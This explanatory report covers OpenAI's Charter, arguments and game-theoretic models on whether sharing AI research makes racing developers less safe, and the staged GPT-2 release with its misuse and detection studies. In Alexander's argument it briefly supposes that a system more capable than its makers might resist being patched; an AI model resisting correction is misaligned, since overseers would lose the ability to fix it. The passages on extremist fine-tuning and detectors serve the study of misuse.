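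The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause in September 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, the company had given little public indication of how it regarded the obligation. Farrow and Marantz thought the moment to act on it had arguably come in June 2025, when Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", but he did not offer to stop competing with anyone. Stopping would also have become much more expensive, since OpenAI has committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

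In October 2026 Altman told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A Chinese account of the talk, 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), describes one of them as merging OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into one company. A merger would spare OpenAI from deciding which rival deserved its help, but it would put three of the leading AI developers under one management, and OpenAI promised in the same Charter to avoid enabling an undue concentration of power.

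## Arguments and models on whether sharing makes AI safer

OpenAI's founders initially thought the future would be safest with powerful AI in many people's hands rather than in a single merged project. Goertzel and Pitt had made a similar case in 2012 for publishing AGI code, but OpenAI had $1 billion in pledges and famous backers, and critics responded within a week.

### The case for many AIs

*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes at length an interview that Musk and Altman gave the journalist Steven Levy when OpenAI launched in December 2015. Musk said that some people favoured many AIs and others a small number, and added, "We think probably many is good." Altman promised that "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." People who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share their changes.

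Levy asked whether this would also help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to restrain an occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

For this to work, people must be able to control their AIs, the AIs must have roughly similar abilities, and defence must be about as easy as attack. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of a microbe that is cheap to engineer but too expensive to guard against. If enough independent people could make it, someone would eventually release it, however many others were well-meaning.

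### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published his essay six days after OpenAI's launch. He thought the person to worry about was Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first, rather than Dr. Evil. He imagined Dr. Amoral racing Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident that it is safe. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will join her and give her a lead. But if she publishes her designs while she is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on.

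Alexander's argument depends on a hard takeoff and on powerful AI being hard to control. In support of the first premise, he pointed out that a fairly small biological difference separates chimpanzees from people, and suggested that researchers who had built a program as clever as a cow might need only to make it bigger. In support of the second, he noted that Google Maps still occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff, even after years of work by excellent engineers. Google can patch its maps, but a system more capable than its makers might resist being patched.

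The table shows how the argument changes with these premises. Alexander did not separately discuss AI that improves slowly but is hard to control, so the entry for that case extends his reasoning.

| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability rises slowly** | Sharing prevents a monopoly, but governments and competitors could deal with one anyway | Developers have time to find faults, though careless ones can cause accidents meanwhile |
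| **Capability rises fast** | Whoever acts first could overpower everyone, so sharing also helps Dr. Evil | The least careful developer decides what happens |

Alexander's argument also assumed that Dr. Good was ahead. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A laboratory that far behind has few secrets worth stealing, and publishing may help it recruit and catch up. Alexander partly recognised this, and wondered whether OpenAI was an "act of desperation" by careful people who could see less careful ones getting further ahead.

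How much a published design helps Dr. Amoral also depends on what he lacks. It would give him the ideas he is missing, but if he needs computers, it helps only if he can afford to run it. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI could not build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and that he could not tell whether computers were also too slow. On that view, key ideas were the scarcest thing OpenAI might produce, and it was planning to give them away.

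The two sides also weighed the dangers differently. Alexander would have preferred constitutional government to a world run by Google, but he did not think rule by Google was a danger comparable to human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely and dictatorship fairly likely could accept all his reasoning about takeoff and still favour openness. People who worked on AI safety were divided on this. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI.

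### What OpenAI's founders accepted in 2016

On 2 January 2016, a sender whose name is redacted in the released emails sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. The sender warned that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within an hour.

Sutskever did not dispute Alexander's conclusion about a hard takeoff. As AI got nearer, he wrote, it would "make sense to start being less open". He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", but that sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

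When Sutskever summarised the essay, he replaced Alexander's careless developer with an unscrupulous one who had a huge amount of hardware. That makes the problem look easier, because a laboratory can try to keep its work away from obviously unscrupulous developers, but a careless one may be a respected competitor who sincerely believes that the testing has been thorough.

In March a fact checker from Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer and showed it to Musk, who replied, "Sounds good." Brockman wrote that OpenAI thought giving away its research was best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits.

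Three months after Altman's promise to Levy, openness had become a temporary policy. Brockman's draft was more candid than the promise, but it left out recruitment, the only reason Sutskever had given in January for sharing everything. Brockman also repeated the argument that many AIs of similar ability could restrain a bad actor, though he said OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers. He did not explain who would decide whether a technology was dangerous, and neither he nor Sutskever said how close to AGI OpenAI would have to be before it shared less.

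### Bostrom on what to share

In his 2017 article, Bostrom considered the same plan of starting open and closing later. He saw an advantage in it, because anything a laboratory publishes many years before advanced AI will probably have spread by then anyway. But he also saw that if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a laboratory had closed for safety or for profit.

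Bostrom's main contribution was to separate kinds of openness that Altman and Alexander had mostly discussed together. DeepMind's founders knew his arguments well, since he thanked Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, among others, for comments on the article.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and code | Good for now, but risky close to advanced AI | Competitors end up closer together |
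| Data | Much the same as for code | Privacy can be an extra problem |
| Safety methods | Good, if little else leaks | Outsiders can find mistakes |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but developers may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Rivals have less reason to fear losing |

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and the leader's advantage shrinks. Bostrom supposed that a developer could finish the controls for an advanced AI only after building the rest of it, and that this took another six months. A developer with a year's lead could finish the controls and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to skip the work or let a competitor go first. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

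Bostrom also doubted that having many AIs would protect people. If developers all copied the same published design, their systems might share the same fault. Openness would not always prevent a small group from taking power either. If the world has plenty of computers and lacks only one idea, publishing everything else lets a small team supply that idea and take power.

His conclusion depends partly on how much future generations count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who strongly prioritize those alive today have a reason to want advanced AI sooner, and openness may speed it up. People who give future generations equal weight have more reason to accept a delay that makes extinction less likely.

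Bostrom called sharing safety methods "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. That condition can be hard to meet. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that safety research can make AI more capable and help a rival country catch up. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's power grid or telephone network, for example, might require detailed knowledge of those systems.

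The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, judged that this danger outweighed the benefit for much of its own work. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep new research private by default and publish a result only if it decided there was a good reason to. MIRI worried that learning how to build reliable AI systems would also help people build powerful ones. It also wanted its researchers to be able to pursue ideas without first considering whether they were safe to publish. The policy gave up much of the benefit that Bostrom hoped would come from openness about safety, because outside experts could not correct research that MIRI kept private.

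In 2015 Altman had proposed openness with regulators about capabilities. Bostrom thought such openness would help a government see when to intervene, or even to take over a leading project, and that officials would not need the technical details. But he added in a note that in one simple model he had helped construct, this openness made disaster more likely, even when it revealed nothing about how to build AI.

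### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Shulman worked on the paper while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*.

Each team starts with a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

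A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − *D*. Winning in this way is worth just under *s* − *D* to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

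*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can raise its safety level to *D*/*e* without provoking the follower, and has no reason to stop below that, because extra safety makes its own AI more likely to work.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without being undercut. If it chose 0.5, the follower would undercut it, because the follower would get almost 0.3 by doing so and only 0.25 by standing aside. At 0.4, the follower would get about 0.2 either way. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team. If the lead were 0.5 or more, the leader could choose complete safety.

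Sutskever's distinction between sharing the science and sharing the benefits matters in this model. Publishing methods may narrow the lead, *D*. If *D* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Sharing the benefits lowers *e* because it makes losing less painful. If *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while the lead stays at 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. However, a promise to share benefits lowers *e* only if rivals believe it.

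### Three information conditions

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no information, where no team knows any team's capability, even its own; private information, where each team knows only its own; and public information, where every team knows everyone's. With two teams, safety is µ/(2*e*) with no information, *c*/(1 + *e*) with private information and *D*/*e* for the leader with public information, each capped at 1.

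The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
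| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance helps because a team cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety will change the result. In the top row, if both teams start with complete safety and one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has now added a 1% chance of disaster. That lowers its expected payoff by 0.005, so it gains nothing overall.

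A team that knows it is 0.2 behind knows exactly how much safety to give up to turn a certain loss into a certain win. The leader knows this too, so it cuts its own safety in advance.

With private information, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if the other team is also weak, which becomes rare as µ grows. At the highest enmity, raising µ from 2 to 4 cuts the danger to a quarter of its earlier level under private information. Under public information the danger falls only to a little more than half, because it requires only that the two teams be close in capability.

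Armstrong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, but their formulas do not always support this. In the top row of the table, public information is safer than private, and they acknowledge in the body of the paper that this can happen when enmity and µ are both low. At an enmity of 0.5, private information becomes safer than public when µ rises above about 1.7.

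Adding competitors usually makes disaster more likely. With public information, enmity of 0.5 and µ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge. OpenAI made a promise along these lines in its Charter five years later.

Economists are familiar with games in which players would be better off knowing less. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits the point to Thomas Schelling's work of 1960 and gives an example involving an attacker and a defender who may be strong or weak. An AI that knows the defender is strong will say so publicly, because this deters an attack. But then the attacker can infer from the AI's silence that the defender is weak, and on average the defender does worse than if the AI had known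 nothing.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Nobody can choose the safest of the three conditions as a policy, because it requires teams not to know their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this condition, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A laboratory that regularly tests its own models knows more about its abilities, so its practical choice is between private and public information. In the 2013 model, neither is always safer.

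Secrecy may also make rivals trust each other less, as Armstrong and colleagues noted. That could increase enmity and cancel the benefit of secrecy. In the table, two teams with µ of 2, enmity of 0.5 and public information face a 23% chance of disaster. If secrecy doubled their enmity, the chance would rise to 33%.

The result also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model (*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023), a higher score only makes winning more likely, and a number they call decisiveness determines how much more. At a decisiveness of 1, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time. At 6 it wins 77% of the time, and at very high values it almost always wins.

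In the plotted example with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, a follower gains so little by cutting corners that both teams quickly become more careful, and a team that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble. When decisiveness is infinite, the formulas give the same *D*/*e* as the older model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the US learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Better information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans learned that they were closely behind and sped up. These cases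 do not test the theory, because many other things influenced both governments.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for ideas and high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one. By that reasoning, news about AI capabilities was fairly harmless in 2016, when Sutskever thought the key ideas were missing. It would become more dangerous once developers could reliably improve a system by adding computing power, which is also when a government would most need the news.

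### When developers can respond to each other

In both models, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others, whereas real laboratories watch each other for years. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies are more likely to cooperate on developing AI responsibly if they trust each other, share the gains from cooperating and all suffer if cooperation fails. They also argued that cooperation is more likely if a careful company loses little when a competitor is careless, and if the careless competitor gains little.

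Several of these conditions resemble a low *e*. The race model does not include trust, which companies usually need some information to build. Askell and her co-authors therefore wanted to open more of AI development to suitable oversight, but they did not formally work out how much information companies would need.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. In the model, AI safety improves at a steady rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can promise to keep pace with safety as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other breaks away.

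This threat works only if a firm soon finds out that its competitor has broken away. Fudenberg and Koh supposed that each firm could see the other's AI only after a delay, when the other deployed it. A firm that secretly raced could build up a lead during the delay, so a longer delay made cheating more attractive. Their results depend on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain restraint at all, even with a very short delay.
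- If it is intermediate, they can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough.
- If it is high, they can sustain restraint however long the delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that cheats undetected.

In the intermediate range, slightly more danger can let the firms hold back despite much greater secrecy. With numbers from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples and a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety, a 20% increase in that risk more than doubles the longest delay at which the firms can still hold back.

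This is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found, but it does not show that their mathematics was wrong, because the two models make different assumptions. In the older model, teams choose only once, so a follower can use information about the leader only to decide how many corners to cut. In the newer model, firms can respond to each other, so each can also use the information to check that the other is still holding back. The newer model better describes laboratories that release one system after another, while the older one fits a final sprint that ends before anyone can react. Even in the newer model, two firms that can see each other perfectly may still both race.

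### Warnings that help a rival

A developer may also reveal its progress without meaning to. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, November 2026) models a laboratory that has solid evidence of a dangerous capability in its own AI. If the laboratory publishes a warning, others can fix the weaknesses that the AI might exploit. But a competitor may conclude from the warning that the laboratory is making good progress, and speed up its own research.

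Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most when a competitor speeds up, so they withhold evidence of danger more often. In Ding's main example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The competitor speeds up after 61% of public warnings.

Ding then let laboratories report confidentially to people who could fix the problem, though these reports reached somewhat fewer of them than public warnings did. Many more laboratories reported the danger, and the competitor sped up after only 8% of the remaining public warnings. Without any warnings, the chance of an accident in the example was 3.6%. Public warnings alone lowered it by about 0.02 percentage points, and adding confidential reports lowered it by about 0.16. Because Ding invented the inputs, the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

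Rewarding laboratories for publishing warnings can backfire. When Ding raised the reward in the example, more laboratories published, but the competitor then sped up every time and accidents became more likely than with no warnings. Without outside rewards, warnings always made accidents less likely in the model, because a laboratory that would also suffer in an accident, and had nothing else to gain, would not publish a warning that did more harm than good.

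There is some evidence that news of progress spurs competitors. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But public records do not show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious software vulnerabilities. Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing", which suggests that he saw it as an advertisement as well as a warning.

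Fudenberg and Koh's model favours letting competitors see each other's progress quickly, because the news can reassure a firm that its competitor is holding back. Ding's model favours hiding some progress, because there the news suggests that the competitor is ahead. A neutral monitor might provide the reassurance without revealing who is ahead, by telling each laboratory only whether the others were staying within an agreed limit. In a note to his 2017 article, Bostrom suggested a trusted third party that could follow progress at several organisations and help them coordinate. Such a monitor would face its hardest decision when a laboratory broke the limit. Telling the others could start the race it was meant to prevent, but if it hid the breach, the laboratories could no longer rely on its reassurances.

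## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2, and what researchers thought of sharing

The models of sharing and racing use invented numbers, but in 2019 OpenAI had to decide whether to publish a real system, GPT-2. Some of its staff had already helped list ways to share less.

### The proposals of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI that existed or could plausibly exist within five years. It did not cover accidents or races between developers. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI, and Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board. The authors worried, among other things, that people would use machine-written text to impersonate others or sway public opinion.

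They suggested that researchers in sensitive areas assess the risks of a result before publishing it. A laboratory would consider what harm the result could do if everyone had it, then decide how much to release. It could publish a vague description, an outline of the program, or the full code with a trained model and instructions. The less it published, the more skill and computing power others would need to reproduce the work. Computer security researchers already do something similar when they show that an attack is possible without releasing a working tool.

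Brundage and colleagues also suggested sharing some information about what AI systems can do only with trusted parties, much as companies already exchange reports of cyber attacks through dedicated centres. A participating laboratory might have to show that it had good security, or agree to random inspections by the other members or an outside agency. If the group decided that wider circulation would do no harm, the laboratory would publish. More people would then look for dangers than any one laboratory employs, but they left open how to decide whom to trust.

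Another idea was central access licensing, in which a provider keeps the model and sets terms for using it, such as limits on speed. OpenAI used this arrangement for GPT-3 in 2020. Some people at the workshop behind the 2018 report thought that concentrating power in such providers was the biggest threat from AI.

The authors offered these as ideas to investigate, and doubted that restricting code would stop well-funded attackers. They also warned developers not to use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness", and asked them to explain their reasons publicly.

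### Four models in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, but GPT-2 could continue a passage coherently for a page or more. About half of its attempts on popular topics were reasonable, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, spam and abuse, so it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, samples and a much smaller version of the model. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited its Charter's forecast that it would publish less, called the decision an experiment, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

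The public therefore learned on the first day what GPT-2 could do, but could not run it. Altman had drawn a similar distinction between capabilities and methods in 2015, but the GPT-2 paper also described much of the method. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first.

The table shows the four releases. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and models with more of them usually write better.

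| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the model released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and samples |
| May | 355 million | Text written by all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector and an updated report |

In February, OpenAI announced no stages and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced staged release in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its position. Yet in November, OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan". Changing a plan as evidence arrives is sensible, but OpenAI did not say how bad a finding would have to be to stop the next release. It listed only the factors it was weighing, so outsiders could not check its decisions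 against a standard.

### Who got early access

From May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions with selected researchers. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) named four partners in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Cornell University studied whether GPT-2's text fooled readers, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect it. The University of Oregon tested the model for bias. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism looked at how extremists might use it.

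Partners could use the model only for agreed research. They could not pass it on or use it commercially, and they had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. They needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

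These terms gave OpenAI a say over whether evidence about its own decision was published. Limiting that say to safety grounds helped, but OpenAI judged what counted as a safety problem, and a study showing how easily someone could misuse GPT-2 might well have qualified. Still, OpenAI published Middlebury's unwelcome findings about extremist propaganda in its own report.

OpenAI also discussed GPT-2 with defence and intelligence policymakers, and in June it testified to Congress about synthetic media. It did this voluntarily and chose what to tell them. In its February announcement it had asked governments to measure the progress of AI capabilities more systematically, as Clark had asked Congress to do in 2018.

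### Readers, detectors and forums

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories. An early experiment used stories that people had hand-picked as the most convincing. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged these stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

Kreps and McCain then tested stories that no person had selected, since a large disinformation campaign might skip that step. OpenAI used each of the three larger versions of GPT-2 to generate 300 continuations of the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added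 the three ratings and converted the total to a score from 1 to 10.

| Model | Average credibility score | Equivalent average rating out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though the largest got 19 perfect scores and the 774-million-parameter version got 14. Readers often explained away mistakes. Some suspected "fake news", but none wrote that a machine might have produced the story. One reader of a story by the 355-million version did notice that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

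OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. This is reasonable for a single step, because people could already use the 774-million-parameter version. But a developer that always compares a new model with the last one it released can, after many small increases, release a model it would not have released in one step. The score rose by 0.84 from the 355-million-parameter version to the full model, more than four times the final increase of 0.19. All the stories also began from the same news article, so the results may not apply to other subjects.

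The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on texts by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists. The resulting models quickly picked up each group's vocabulary and usually kept to its arguments, although one that imitated the far right produced a brief attack on Christianity. An existing detector recognised few of the models' texts as machine-written. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even a few positive results from one network of accounts would have been a good reason to investigate.

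OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and the detector is right about 95% of both kinds. It would correctly flag 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human-written ones, so 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written. With 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 10. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and recommended combining detectors with human judgement and other evidence, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

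OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no harmful code. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning and had lost interest by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues blamed media coverage of the February announcement for the discussion, so OpenAI's warning had probably given some people the idea of misusing the model.

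They acknowledged that this method would miss skilled criminals and state-backed groups, who do not plan their work on public forums. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

### The students who copied it

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations difficult because they concerned unreleased systems and it often did not know whom to contact. No group had yet published a full-size model.

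Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did so later that month. They had never worked on language models. *OpenGPT-2* valued the computing at about $50,000 and suggested that slower methods would cost much less. Google provided the computers through a research programme, without endorsing the students' views.

They started from the published code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and changed it to train the way GPT-2 had. For training data, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well, as OpenAI had done. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

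The $50,000 understates the cost of copying GPT-2 from scratch, because Grover's developers had already written much of the code. This also shows that a laboratory achieves little by keeping its code private when another publishes something similar. OpenAI similarly concluded that the effect of its decision depended on what others published, and that laboratories needed better ways to talk to each other. Gokaslan and colleagues had tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers, without success.

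They published their model because so many people could have made one, and because they thought large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also intended to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy complained at length about Google's documentation for its AI chips and software.

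The company released its full model on 5 November, more than two months after the students released their version. OpenAI's delay therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months rather than nine. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading the students' training data nearly 500,000 times a month. By 2024, a program by Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

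### Publicity and reproducibility

Some researchers dismissed OpenAI's caution as a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported, while OpenAI maintained that it was an important experiment in handling high-stakes research. The critics had some evidence, since OpenAI advertised jobs at the end of the February announcement and launched a company the next month to raise money from investors.

But OpenAI had also written that others could copy GPT-2, which would be odd if it wanted the model to sound uniquely powerful. Much of the drama came from the press. The phrase "too dangerous to release" in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI may have welcomed the attention and still meant what it said about misuse.

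OpenAI eventually released GPT-2, which is evidence against a purely commercial motive because the company gave away something it could have tried to sell. The following year it kept GPT-3 private and sold access to it, so secrecy served both safety and revenue, as Bostrom had foreseen.

Others objected that OpenAI was abandoning open research. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called the February announcement the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source". Withholding the model and data made OpenAI's results harder to check. For example, Gokaslan and colleagues could not tell whether they had filtered their web pages as OpenAI had, because OpenAI never published its criteria.

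*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published on fast.ai the day after the announcement, made a case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention. The post did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, and agreed with Brundage and colleagues that more kinds of experts should join the debate. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that AI research could keep progressing only if developers considered misuse.

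OpenAI offered researchers a partial substitute for the full model through its partnerships and its collection of machine-written text. The collection removed much of the basis for arguing that defenders needed the model itself, because OpenAI detected GPT-2's writing better with a different, smaller model than with a version of GPT-2 of similar size. Someone building a detector therefore mainly needed examples, and in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 for each version and setting. Researchers outside the four partner institutions got much less if they wanted to study how the full model worked or to improve it.

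### What the absence of harm can show

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was consistent both with GPT-2 being harmless and with the delay having prevented harm.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the delay worked and that GPT-2 was never dangerous. The chance of seeing no serious misuse by November is 90% if the delay worked and 95% if GPT-2 was never dangerous. After seeing none, the observer should put the chance that the delay worked at 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%. These figures are invented, but any two similar percentages would leave the observer almost as uncertain as before.

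People may also have misused GPT-2 without OpenAI noticing. Its monitoring was least able to detect the most skilled groups. Even perfect monitoring up to November would have covered a period when the public had only OpenAI's three smaller models and, from late August, the students' copy.

That copy provides a slightly better test because, for more than two months, anyone could download a model about as good as the full GPT-2, and OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that releasing the original in August would not have caused an immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about a release in February, when detectors were worse and fewer people knew what such models could do. Criminals may also have needed more than two months to build something useful.

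The delay gave researchers time to build detectors and run the Cornell and Middlebury studies before OpenAI released the full model. This work could protect people only if websites and readers used the results. OpenAI also hoped that the public would learn to mistrust what it read, but the Cornell readers who excused GPT-2's errors apparently still had little of that mistrust in October.

OpenAI had more visible influence on other developers. It reported that the AI company Hugging Face and Grover's developers had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, explaining that this matched what was already public. According to *Decoding Large-Language Models* (2024), the developers of OPT, a later family of models, also gave them to researchers before a wider release, citing bias and harmful uses.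 Models kept growing despite this caution about releases. By August 2019, the chip maker Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's.

### What researchers thought in 2019

Between the August and November releases, a group of social scientists (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues) asked AI researchers about publishing and about who should shape AI. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019.

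Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). The table compares their average ratings with those of 2,000 US adults, who answered similar but not identical questions in 2018.

| Organisation | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations, such as AAAI | 2.12 | 1.35 |
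| An intergovernmental research organisation, like CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | – |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44, for nonprofits such as OpenAI |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| US military | 0.73, from researchers in the US | 1.56 |
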